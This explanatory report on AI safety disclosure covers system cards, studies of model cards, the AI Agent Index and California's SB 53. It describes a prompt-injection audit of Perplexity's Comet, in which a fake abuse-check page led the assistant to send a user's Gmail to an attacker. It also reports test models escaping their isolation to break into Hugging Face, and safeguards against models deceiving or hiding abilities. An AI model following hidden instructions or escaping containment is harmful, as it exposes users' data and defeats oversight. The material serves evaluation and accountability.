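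| GPT-6 Astra, all unwanted outcomes | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, data leaks only | 4.3% | 4.5% |

These figures distinguish how each model behaves on its own from how it behaves with the product's instructions. Sol depended heavily on the instructions to behave well, while Astra behaved nearly as well without them. The instructions did not reduce Astra's data leaks, so a company worried about confidential files would need some other safeguard.

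### One risk across the cards: users who disclose self-harm

To compare how two chatbots respond when a user says they have been hurting themselves, an evaluator would want to know which conversations each developer tested, how many there were, who or what graded the replies, what counted as a success, and what score would have delayed the release.

OpenAI describes three relevant tests in the Astra card. The first uses conversations about self-harm and violence in which the danger is clear only when the messages are read together. OpenAI also runs this test with "safety context", a safeguard outside the model that combines warning signs from several conversations. In the second, a simulated user talks with the model at length and reacts to its answers, which can expose problems that appear only after many exchanges. The third covers users under 18 and applies stricter rules, with the protections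 for teenagers switched on.

Astra did better than Sol on all three tests. OpenAI's descriptions omit the number of conversations, the identity of the grader and any pass mark, so an outsider can learn what kind of test to build but could not reproduce the scores.

In the second test, OpenAI reports the share of the model's messages that comply with its policies. This share can be high even when many conversations contain a harmful reply. Suppose a test has 100 conversations, each with 20 messages from the model, and 20 of the conversations contain one harmful reply each. The model would score 99%, because 1,980 of its 2,000 messages are safe, although one conversation in five went wrong. For a user at risk, the share of conversations that go wrong is probably more important, because a single bad reply can cause harm.

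Some of the improvement over Sol may come from the choice of test cases. OpenAI built the long simulated conversations around situations that its existing models were not yet handling well. A new model will tend to look better on these cases because they target its predecessors' weak points. OpenAI acknowledges this effect in its jailbreak tests, where it expected the older models to score lower because it had designed the prompts to defeat them. The same caution seems right for the self-harm results. A fairer comparison would add new conversations chosen without looking at any model's mistakes.

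In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic reported regressions in how Fable 5 handled suicide and self-harm, and found that its standing instructions on claude.ai largely dealt with them. This disclosure is more useful than a high average score to a company that builds a counselling app on the same model without those instructions.

In the other two documents, the headings make it less clear where an evaluator would find any results on self-harm. xAI divides its main safety assessment into malicious use and loss of control, and a distressed user fits neither heading well. Google's chapter on severe risks covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. Both companies may still test for self-harm.

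A useful entry could be as short as this invented example: "We tested 500 conversations written with clinicians. The user discloses self-harm directly in half of them and indirectly in the other half. A model graded the replies, and clinicians checked 100 of its grades and agreed with 94. A conversation fails if any reply encourages self-harm or ignores the disclosure. We required a 98% pass rate before release and measured 98.6%, with the website's instructions in place." This reveals no test questions or trade secrets, and it would give outsiders several things to dispute, such as whether 98% is high enough.

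### Why 99% and 90% cannot be ranked

Even with entries like that, scores from different tests cannot be ranked against each other. Suppose developer A reports 99% safe replies on easy prompts, in which users state the danger outright, and developer B reports 90% on hard prompts, in which users only hint at it. The two sets of invented results below both fit these scores.

| | Easy prompts | Hard prompts |
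|---|---|---|
| Case 1, developer A | **99%** | 80% |
| Case 1, developer B | 99.5% | **90%** |
| Case 2, developer A | **99%** | 95% |
| Case 2, developer B | 97% | **90%** |

The published scores are in bold. B's model is safer on both kinds of prompt in the first case, and A's is safer on both in the second. The cards would be identical in both cases, so the only way to rank the models is to run them on the same prompts.

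Testing both models on the same prompts might still not show which is safer. If model A responds safely in 99% of ordinary conversations and 80% of hard ones, while model B does so in 98% and 90%, the better model depends on how often hard conversations occur. When one conversation in a hundred is hard, A handles 98.8% of all conversations safely and B 97.9%. When one in five is hard, A handles 95.2% safely and B 96.4%. People building a service for teenagers in crisis and people building a tool for writing spreadsheets could reasonably choose different models.

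Readers also need to know the number of prompts to tell whether a two-point lead is real. A score of 90% has a margin of error of roughly 8 percentage points either way on 50 prompts, but under one point on 5,000.

OpenAI's card shows how much results can depend on the choice of measure. Astra resisted 99.79% of hidden instructions in the company's internal prompt injection tests. Gray Swan, using a benchmark of 1,810 attacks, estimated that an attacker who could try 15 times per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time, down from 27.0% for Sol. The number of tries explains part of the gap. If Astra failed 0.21% of the time on each try and the tries were independent, an attacker would succeed about 3% of the time over 15 tries. The rest presumably comes from differences in the attacks and the settings. Gray Swan's figure is more relevant to a company deciding whether to let Astra read its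 email, because real attackers can usually try more than once.

### What studies of many cards found

Model documentation also varies beyond the leading developers. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, compared the documents for five leading models and then analysed 100 cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They found 947 different section titles. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them, information about evaluation under 52 and the licence under 8. Searching the cards for the heading "Intended use" will therefore miss much of what developers wrote about use.

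More than 90% of the 100 cards covered the model's architecture, its computing needs and the measures used to evaluate it. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation and about 60% mentioned bias, often only in general terms. About 20% covered interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

Meta's Llama 4, one of the five leading models, has weights that anyone can download. Its documentation emphasises the environmental footprint, fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) and quantization (compressing a model so that it runs on cheaper hardware). This emphasis suits readers who will run and modify the model themselves. Mamirov and colleagues found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety evaluations, while Anthropic's card for Claude 4.5 had the most detailed reporting on the system as a whole.

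They also built an automatic scorecard worth 100 points. Safety evaluation is worth 25 points, severe and other critical risks 20, training data 15, and energy use 1. For each subsection (the paper refers to 23, but its table lists 36), a program searches the web for public documents. Three language models then label the information "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent", and a majority vote settles disagreements. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3.

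Developers lost the most points on deception (148 out of a possible 200), false statements (124) and child safety (116). Each of these subsections is worth 4 points for each of the 50 models. No subsection is specifically about self-harm, so a developer could score full marks without publishing anything on it.

xAI scored around 80% on this scorecard, among the highest of any developer, yet it was joint last in Stanford's index with 14 out of 100. Some of the difference may reflect newer documents, since Stanford assessed Grok 3 and Mamirov and colleagues reviewed the card for Grok 4.1. Much of it probably comes from the weights. xAI's card concentrates on refusals, resistance to attack and dangerous capabilities, which earn many points on the scorecard and few in the index. Neither number is wrong, but "transparent" has a different meaning in each.

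The scorecard is inexpensive to produce, but its results are checked less. Mamirov and colleagues do not report how often the language models' labels agree with human judgements. The Stanford researchers had to check everything their AI agent collected. The scorecard is useful for finding gaps to investigate, but a reader should check the document itself before accusing a company of leaving something out.

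The largest of these studies covers open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Cards matter more for these models because the developer cannot add a filter or withdraw access once people have their own copies. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) checked the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026 for safety terms, usage rules and licences.

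| What they looked for | Models out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Any model card | 498 |
| Safety-specific information | 376 |
| An explicit licence | 425 |
| An acceptable use policy | 106 |

Nearly every model had a card, but only about one in five models came with rules on how people may use them. The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance terms a card contained, so heavy use does not seem to push developers to document more. The developer's identity was a much better predictor. Cards from Meta and Google tended to contain many safety terms, while those for Qwen, the models of the Chinese company Alibaba, tended to contain few.

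Qwen models made up 96 of the 500 models. Alibaba has published a usage policy for them, but neither the cards nor the licences refer to it. Most of the models carry a standard open-source licence that places no limits on use, so someone who downloads one could follow every document that comes with it without learning that the policy exists. Documentation for models from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, covered the whole range from sparse to extensive, so it would be a mistake to treat Chinese developers as a single group.

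Counting words is a crude method because a card can score for warning that the model "may generate harmful content" even if no one ran a test. Chae and colleagues criticize such warnings and found that safety sections often omit the test procedure, the failures observed and the conditions under which the safeguards fail. Their counts are best read as an upper limit on useful safety information.

Chae and colleagues also identify a problem that tests alone cannot solve. Many developers train models partly on the output of other models, or have another model grade the answers during training. A new model can inherit behavior this way, including when it refuses requests, and users cannot tell where that behavior came from. The researchers propose a separate "safety card" that would disclose which models influenced the new one, how the developer trained it to behave safely, and test results specific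 enough to use.

### Evaluation Cards: tracing a score to its evidence

Several groups have proposed standard ways to report tests, including STREAM, which covers chemical and biological evaluations, and Dhar and colleagues' EvalCards. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) finds that each covers part of what should accompany a result, but neither provides a format for recording individual test runs or a tool for monitoring what developers publish.

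Their project is separate from EvalCards, despite the similar name. They reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice, extracted 730 recommendations and sorted them by stage of testing. The last column below shows how each stage applies to the self-harm example.

| Stage | What the framework covers | For a test on self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The goal, the quality being measured, whether the test measures it, how people wrote the items, research ethics | What counts as a disclosure, and who wrote the conversations |
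| Before the test | The protocol, scoring rules, held-back items, baselines, overlap with training data, signs that a model recognises the test | The rule for a failed reply, and whether the model trained on similar conversations |
| During the test | Logs, settings, changes made along the way, analysis | The model version and the instructions in force |
| Afterwards | Access to the data, later use and maintenance | Whether outside researchers can obtain the conversations |
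| Publication | Openness about results and process, replication | Enough detail for someone else to repeat the test |

The software assembles each card from existing public databases of test results, benchmark descriptions and model details, so developers do not have to fill in a form. It leaves a field blank where it finds nothing. Reuel and colleagues chose this approach because evaluators have rarely used earlier checklists, which duplicate work they already do for system cards. As a result, the software covers only what is likely to appear in published documents, so it mostly omits pilot runs and commitments made before a test.

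Every score also gets a path with up to five levels. In the example given, GPT-5 has a reported score of 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark. The path lists the MATH family of tests, the organisation that compiled the results, the version (MATH-500), its advanced section and the scoring rule (accuracy). If another company's "MATH" score came from a different version or section, the path would show this. For safety tests, the same method could distinguish a "self-harm" score on single messages from one on long conversations.

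The software then attaches four kinds of signal to the results:

- **Reproducibility:** whether the report includes the settings needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template and the limit on answer length.
- **Completeness:** how many of the framework's fields have an entry.
- **Provenance:** whether the developer or someone else reported the result, and which risks apply to the benchmark.
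- **Comparability:** whether the set-up differed between reports, and how far their scores diverge.

Reuel and colleagues examined about 102,000 results from 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method. Where a developer and an outside party both reported on the same thing, the outside parties filled in 16.6% of the fields for these settings and the developers filled in none. The median benchmark had entries for only 10.7% of the documentation fields.

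Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, so there was no second result to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. These differences may come from different settings rather than errors, but so many settings are missing that readers often cannot tell. This is a good reason not to base a decision on a single reported score.

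The completeness signal is the easiest of the four to misread. A developer could test a model on ten obvious messages about self-harm and fill in every field, publishing all the settings, the messages and the scoring rule. Another could work with clinicians to test thousands of difficult conversations and publish only a paragraph. The first developer's card would look far better, although its test would reveal little about how the model treats a person who only hints at being in danger. Complete documentation can help an evaluator discover that a test is weak, but the evaluator still has to read the entries and judge the test.

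## The AI Agent Index: what is disclosed about products built on models

Companies often build products on another developer's model, and the model's system card may be the only detailed safety document a buyer can find. The AI Agent Index records what is public about the products themselves. It covers AI agents, which are products that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a company database.

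The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), documented 67 agents and found that developers published plenty about what their agents could do but little about safety. A later edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), covers 30 agents in more depth. Leon Staufer of the University of Cambridge led it, with colleagues at MIT, Harvard, Stanford and other institutions. It was published in February 2026 and describes what was public on 31 December 2025. There seems to be no newer edition, so the latest figures are almost a year old.

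### Thirty agents, 45 fields each

The AI Agent Index used language models with web search to find 95 candidates, then applied three sets of criteria. First, an agent had to work with little supervision, pursue a broad goal through at least three tool calls made on its own, take actions that affect the world, not just converse, and handle loosely worded tasks. Second, it had to be prominent, which it could show through 10,000 searches, 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, or a developer that was worth at least $1 billion or belonged to a recognised group such as the Frontier Model Forum. Third, it had to be a public, general-purpose product usable without programming skills.

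Twelve of the 30 agents in the index are chat products, such as ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic's Claude Code. Five mainly operate a browser, a computer or a phone. The other 13 are enterprise platforms where businesses build their own agents for work such as sales and customer support.

For each agent the researchers filled in 45 fields about the product, its maker, its technical design, the control users keep over it, its conduct towards websites and other people, and its safety. There are eight safety fields:

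- guardrails against harmful actions
- sandboxing, which isolates an agent so that its mistakes cannot spread
- the types of risk that the developer evaluated
- internal safety results
- third-party testing
- benchmark results
- rewards or procedures for people who report flaws
- known incidents

Seven researchers filled in the fields, and a second person reviewed every entry. They used only public information and ran no tests of their own. "None found" means they found no public information, while "None" means they confirmed the absence.

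On 12 December 2025, Staufer and colleagues emailed each company a link to its draft entry and asked for corrections by 11 January. About 23% responded in some form, but only four of the 30 made substantive comments. They note that the first edition had a better response because it included academic projects, whose authors tended to reply. The four weeks also included Christmas and New Year, which probably reduced responses. Companies can still send corrections through a form on the project's website.

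### What the makers of agents disclose

Only four agents had a system card of their own, according to Staufer and colleagues: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. For 25 of the 30, the researchers found no internal safety results. For 23 they found no information about third-party testing, and they name only three agents with documented testing: Claude, ChatGPT and Codex. (These last two counts do not add up to 30, perhaps because some entries were unclear or did not apply.)

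The count of four agents with their own system cards may be too high. Half of Claude Code's eight safety entries, including those for internal results and third-party testing, refer to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which covers misuse of agents and attacks on tool use but is a card for the model, not for Claude Code. The AI Agent Index website's list of the 30 agents has no entry named Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Elsewhere, the paper lists only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use as having a dedicated card.

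Disclosure varied a good deal by type of product:

| Type of agent | Agents | Safety fields with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Enterprise | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |

In all, 135 of the 240 safety fields were empty, or 56%. Across the other 37 fields, the figure was about 8%. (The press release, University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, gives slightly different percentages and puts browser agents last, so the paper is the better one to quote.)

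The large AI companies disclosed the most. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, while Manus and Moonshot AI's Kimi agent had information in one each. Disclosure also varies between products from the same company. OpenAI has cards for ChatGPT Agent and Codex, but its browser, ChatGPT Atlas, is not among the four agents with a card. Only one of the five agents from companies incorporated in China had a published safety framework, though the companies behind the others may have unpublished policies.

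Makers of enterprise platforms tend to publish security certificates instead of test results. HubSpot, which sells sales and marketing software, offers a set of agents called Breeze. Its trust page, *Breeze Agents*, lists the same three security frameworks for the agent that answers customers and the one that suggests blog topics. The page gives no test results for either, although a mistake by the agent that answers customers could do far more harm.

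### Why a model's system card does not settle the matter

Suppose a firm uses another company's model to build an assistant that answers customers' emails. The model's system card reports that it usually refuses harmful requests and resists prompt injection. The firm then makes several decisions whose effects the model's developer did not test.

An agent product gives a model tools, such as the ability to send email. In an ordinary chat, a bad answer is text that a person may or may not act on, but an assistant that can send email might disclose a customer's address before anyone has read the message. Permissions determine how much damage such a mistake can do. An assistant that can open one customer's record puts less at risk than one that can search the whole database, even if the model is equally reliable in both.

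The firm also writes the assistant's standing instructions. If it tells the assistant to resolve every request without involving staff, it may undo some of the caution the developer measured. Instructions can have a large effect. In OpenAI's tests, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol behaved much worse without the company's policy on when to ask for approval.

When an assistant has memory, a mistake can cause harm later. An attacker might hide an instruction in an email, which the assistant saves and follows a week later while helping someone else. Tests that use separate conversations would miss this. The product may also lack the model developer's own filters.

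These choices also affect one another. Memory is a bigger risk in an assistant that can send email, and an approval step helps only if it covers the action that goes wrong. Staufer and colleagues therefore argue that valid tests of an agent are hard to build by looking at the model alone, and that buyers and regulators who rely on the model's documents risk "false assurance".

Responsibility is also divided between the model's developer and the firm that builds on it. The developer may not know which tools the firm has connected, and the firm cannot inspect the model's training. If the assistant leaks an address, each can blame a decision the other made. On enterprise platforms such as HubSpot, business customers are a third party because they configure the agents they deploy. By contrast, OpenAI controls both the model and the software around it in ChatGPT Agent, so it could cover the agent's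 browser, code terminal and connections to services such as Google Drive in one document, the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025).

A product's maker can also change which model the product uses. According to the marketing agency Digital Applied, agents made in HubSpot's Breeze Studio had moved from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 by January 2026, while HubSpot's Customer, Prospecting and Data agents stayed on their existing models. An evaluator would need to know which agent a business used, and when, just to know which model's card to read.

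### Perplexity's Comet, worked through

Comet is a web browser with a built-in AI agent, released by the search company Perplexity in July 2025. Perplexity advertises it for "everything that can be delegated, from wrangling inboxes to ordering groceries". The AI Agent Index's entry, *Comet*, lists the company's descriptions of its defences against prompt injection, its security and privacy standards, and its programme for reporting flaws. The index's researchers found no safety framework, internal safety results, third-party testing or sandboxing.

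The Index's entry for Comet lists the model as "unsure", so it is unclear which model's card applies. United Nations University's *Perplexity Comet* names Perplexity's own Sonar, R1, and models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok families. Where developers have published results from their own tests, an evaluator could look up how well each model refuses harmful requests and resists hidden instructions. Comet inherits these strengths and weaknesses, but they may change depending on which model handles a task. The problem is greater for Perplexity's newer agent, Computer, which divides work among 19 models (Fortune, 2026).

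An outside firm had tested Comet before its launch. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes an April 2025 audit that Perplexity paid for. The testers built web pages that stole a user's email when the user asked Comet to summarise the pages. One page posed as an abuse check and told the assistant to copy all the text from a second page, which redirected to Gmail. The assistant copied the user's messages and submitted them to the attacker.

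This attack works only if the model follows the hidden instruction and the browser is logged in to the user's Gmail. A model card can help readers judge the first condition but not the second. A single failed attack is weak evidence that a product is safe, because small details can determine whether an attack works. One fake warning worked only with its accidental spelling mistakes, and when the testers corrected them, the assistant detected the fraud.

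Trail of Bits published its account in February 2026, after the index's cut-off date. The index's "None found" was therefore accurate, but it did not mean that Comet was untested. Perplexity's head of security says the audit helped the company close the gaps before launch, but the account includes no success rates or retest results. After the launch, researchers at Brave, a rival browser maker, found that hidden instructions on web pages could still hijack the assistant.

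Public sources also conflict on how much control users have over Comet. The researchers never saw it ask for approval, but a late-2025 update made it ask permission before logging in or completing a purchase, according to ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant*. The researchers may have used an earlier version or never triggered a permission request. An evaluator could check this quickly by asking Comet to buy something.

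Other problems may have nothing to do with the model. *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* (Chen, 2026) reports that two users sued Perplexity in November 2026 over a Comet setting that is supposed to limit access to browsing history. They allege that the browser sent Perplexity the full address of every page they visited even with the setting off, according to *Perplexity Comet Browser Class Action Over Browsing URLs* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). No court has tested the claim. The alleged fault is in extensions built into the browser, so even a perfect model would not prevent it.

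| Part of Comet | What a model's card can contribute | What an evaluator would still test |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions on web pages | Resistance in the model developer's own tests | How often varied attacks succeed on the current version, with each model and with email logged in |
| Approval | Whether the model tends to ask before acting | Whether Comet asks before every purchase, and also before sending or deleting messages |
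| Memory | Little | Whether an instruction planted in one session affects a later one |
| Isolation | Little | Whether a hijacked agent can reach other accounts or run commands on the user's computer |
| History setting | Nothing | Whether page addresses still leave the computer when the setting is off |

Dotson (2026) reported in *Perplexity launches secure sandbox to make its AI agents secure and powerful* that Perplexity has since launched a sandbox for its agents. An evaluator would have to find out whether Comet's agent runs inside it.

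### When a small firm can rely on the model developer's tests

A small firm could reasonably reply that it cannot repeat a large developer's safety testing and should not have to. Few small firms employ anyone who could judge whether a model helps with biological weapons, and an email assistant adds little to that danger. It would also be wasteful for a thousand firms to run the same test on the same model. Most agents in the index depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that this could simplify evaluation, because evaluators can concentrate on a few models.

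The reply works best for risks that come mainly from the information the model contains or will output. Even then, the firm has to use the version the developer tested and keep any safeguards the results depended on. The reply also works fairly well for a product that can do little harm, such as one that summarises public documents and has no access to accounts.

The model developer's tests don't cover anything the firm adds. The developer cannot test a refund tool it has never seen, or discover that an assistant can open the wrong customer's file. Most companies in the index, including Perplexity and HubSpot, can afford to test their own products, so they cannot cite expense as a reason to rely on the developer's tests. Staufer and colleagues caution that smaller agents may follow different patterns.

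HubSpot's agents are a borderline case. They work mostly with a company's internal data and tools, and Staufer and colleagues call this a "natural sandbox" because it limits the agents' effect on the outside world. But the Customer Agent can also reset passwords and message people on WhatsApp. In *HubSpot Breeze Customer Agent*, the software review site G2 reports that the agent passed an average of 18.5 out of 50 standard tasks and rates its policy compliance at 69%. A buyer could not have worked out either figure from the underlying model's card.

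Testing what the firm has added need not be expensive. The firm could write fifty messages that try to get another customer's details from the email assistant, rerun them whenever the model or instructions change, and read the results. Trail of Bits also recommends giving an agent only the permissions it needs, which leaves less to test. If the assistant only drafts replies and staff send them, the firm can rely on the model developer's work for much more of the product's safety.

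## California's SB 53: transparency reports required by law

Most of the documents discussed so far are voluntary, but since 1 January 2026 California has required developers of the largest AI models to publish some of the same information. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), officially the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires a report with each new model. The biggest developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

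### Who has to report, and when

The law applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would take about 116 days to reach that total. The total includes later training, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), so a model that took 0.9 × 10^26 operations to build and 0.2 × 10^26 to refine exceeds the threshold. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

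Developers disclose so little about computing power that outsiders often can't check whether a model exceeds SB 53's threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions. Among other factors, it must consider whether outsiders can verify that the law applies to a company.

A company that only builds products on someone else's model is not a frontier developer. HubSpot, for example, would not have to publish a report for an agent that runs on GPT-5.

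A frontier developer must publish its report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. Deploying a model means making it available to third parties for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving outsiders access mainly so that they can evaluate the model doesn't count, so a developer can give testers early access without publishing a report.

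SB 53 also doesn't require a public transparency report on a model used only inside the company. That includes experimental models like the ones OpenAI was putting through cybersecurity tests in July 2026, which got past the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

### Checking the GPT-6 Astra card against the list

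SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish seven items of information, and large ones to add four summaries. Developers can include all of this in a longer document, such as a system card. OpenAI met the deadline by publishing its system card for GPT-6 Astra on the day of release.

| Required item | Who owes it | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's website | All | Met: the card is on OpenAI's own site |
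| A way to contact the developer | All | No reported dispute |
| Release date | All | Met: 3 September 2026 |
| Languages supported | All | No reported dispute |
| Types of output, such as text or images | All | No reported dispute |
| Intended uses | All | No reported dispute |
| General restrictions on use | All | OpenAI announced before the release that only a group of testers would at first have access for advanced cybersecurity work |
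| Assessments of catastrophic risk under the developer's framework | Large | Disputed: the card covers cyberattacks but uses a different framework from the one OpenAI wrote for this law |
| Results of those assessments | Large | Disputed: a "Critical" rating for cyberattacks, but no risk tiers |
| Extent of outside evaluators' involvement | Large | At least partly met: the card reports Gray Swan's tests of prompt injection |
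| Other steps taken under the framework | Large | Depends on which framework counts |

The first seven items are easy to check but provide almost no information about safety. A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million could meet the entire reporting requirement in one page without publishing any test results.

The law doesn't specify what "extent" means in the item on outside evaluators, so a developer might satisfy that item by naming a firm. Gray Swan's results, for example, don't show how much outsiders took part in assessing the risk of biological weapons.

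The disputed items depend on which of two documents is OpenAI's legal framework. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out risk tiers in four categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI presented it as an explanation of how its practices align with SB 53 and European rules. But the Astra card uses the older Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that none of OpenAI's major releases between May and mid-September came with tiers.

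The Astra card includes evidence about loss of control, including tests of whether the model works around restrictions. On 9 September OpenAI added a warning that seeing no failures in such tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The card does not assign a tier to this risk. A tier would commit OpenAI to a judgement of how serious the risk is and to the safeguards that go with it.

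If OpenAI assigned tiers but didn't publish them, it may have left a required summary out of the card. If it never assigned them, it may have broken the separate rule that a large developer must comply with its own framework. Outsiders can't tell which happened. The missing tier for harmful manipulation may matter less in California, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention manipulation.

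### Redactions, false statements and penalties

A developer may redact the documents it publishes under SB 53 to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years. An adequate note might read: "We have removed two paragraphs on how testers got past our cyberattack filters, because attackers could copy the method."

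A note explaining a redaction at least gives an evaluator something to ask about. But the law requires only summaries of risk assessments, so a developer can leave out most of the detail without redacting anything, and it does not have to explain the omission.

No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt.

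The exception could matter for Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The company later raised the report's risk rating from "very low" to "low" after learning that its bioweapon filters had been off for contractors. If the state challenged the original rating, Anthropic could argue that it had believed the rating was correct. The outcome would then depend on whether a reasonable company would have checked the contractors' platforms before issuing it.

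Large developers face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Violations include failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited statement, failing to report a serious incident and breaking their own framework. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the biggest developers it is far less. The penalty section covers only large developers, although smaller frontier developers also have to publish reports.

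Only the state's Attorney General can sue for these penalties. An outside evaluator who finds a violation can publish the finding or report it to the Attorney General, but cannot sue the developer under this law. Developers may not forbid staff who work on the risk of serious incidents from reporting violations, or punish them for doing so.

### The complaints against OpenAI

The best-known allegations come from the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. It made the first in February 2026, a few weeks after the law took effect, over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that was the first OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the Midas Project argued that this rating triggered extra safeguards under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework to stop a model from deceiving people,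 sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group claimed that OpenAI had released the model without them.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards are necessary only when a high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in indirect tests, and that the company's internal experts agreed. It also conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model.

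The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks unaided. OpenAI says it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the framework "doesn't look ambiguous" to him.

Even if OpenAI's reading is right, the timing is a problem, because readers of the framework learned of that reading only when the company released the model it applied to. SB 53 depends on developers' promises, so a developer that can wait to explain an unclear promise until it has to apply it has a good deal of freedom.

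In September the Midas Project alleged at least three more violations. Nolan and Forlini identified the releases without risk tiers as the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It said the Preparedness Framework was the foundation of its approach and the newer document explained how its practices fit specific legal requirements.

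That reply doesn't explain why OpenAI published a system of tiers and then left them out of its cards. It might still persuade a court that the Preparedness Framework is the one that counts under SB 53. If it did, OpenAI would have to show that it deals in some other way with the risk of a model evading its developer's control, because SB 53 lists this among the possible sources of catastrophe and the Preparedness Framework has no category for it.

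California seems to have taken no public enforcement action under SB 53 so far. In February the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny any investigation. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a demand for information from OpenAI about the Hugging Face incident and said the office was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with state laws. In November 2026 the state sued OpenAI over the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes unfair competition and public nuisance law, not SB 53, and alleges that the company's published safety assurances were misleading.

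### When developers change their own rules

Large developers can revise their frameworks at any time, but if a change is material, they must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. They don't have to list what they changed, which makes it hard to hold them to earlier promises.

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, measured how much readers miss if they read only a developer's own account of the revisions to its safety framework. Zhu collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions. A change was material if it affected, for example, the scope of a commitment, the threshold that triggers it or how strongly it binds the company. Zhu then checked whether the developer's account would inform a reader of each change.

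In their accounts, developers identified about 36% of material changes. For another 34%, they mentioned the commitment, or the type of commitment, without making clear how it had changed. They did not mention the remaining 30% at all. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Developers failed to identify 70% of these, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

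These figures do not measure how often developers broke the law, because some of the revisions were made before SB 53 took effect and the law does not require a list. The coding also had limited human review. A language model did the first round, Zhu individually reviewed about a third of the entries, and no other person coded them independently. Still, the gap between 36 and 100 is too large for coding mistakes to explain easily.

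A marked-up copy of the old text solves most of the problem. Anthropic publishes these for its Responsible Scaling Policy, and when Zhu checked one in full, it showed all five material changes. Anthropic is less open with the framework it wrote to comply with the law. The framework's change log describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three, so nobody can compare the log with the texts. Developers also replaced nine of the files Zhu had collected, keeping the same web address and version number. Evaluators should therefore save a dated copy, as they should with system cards.

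### Trust but verify

SB 53 is the successor to SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes, and included mandatory audits, a dedicated regulatory board and bans on deploying some models. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend an alternative. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), based its principles on "trust but verify".

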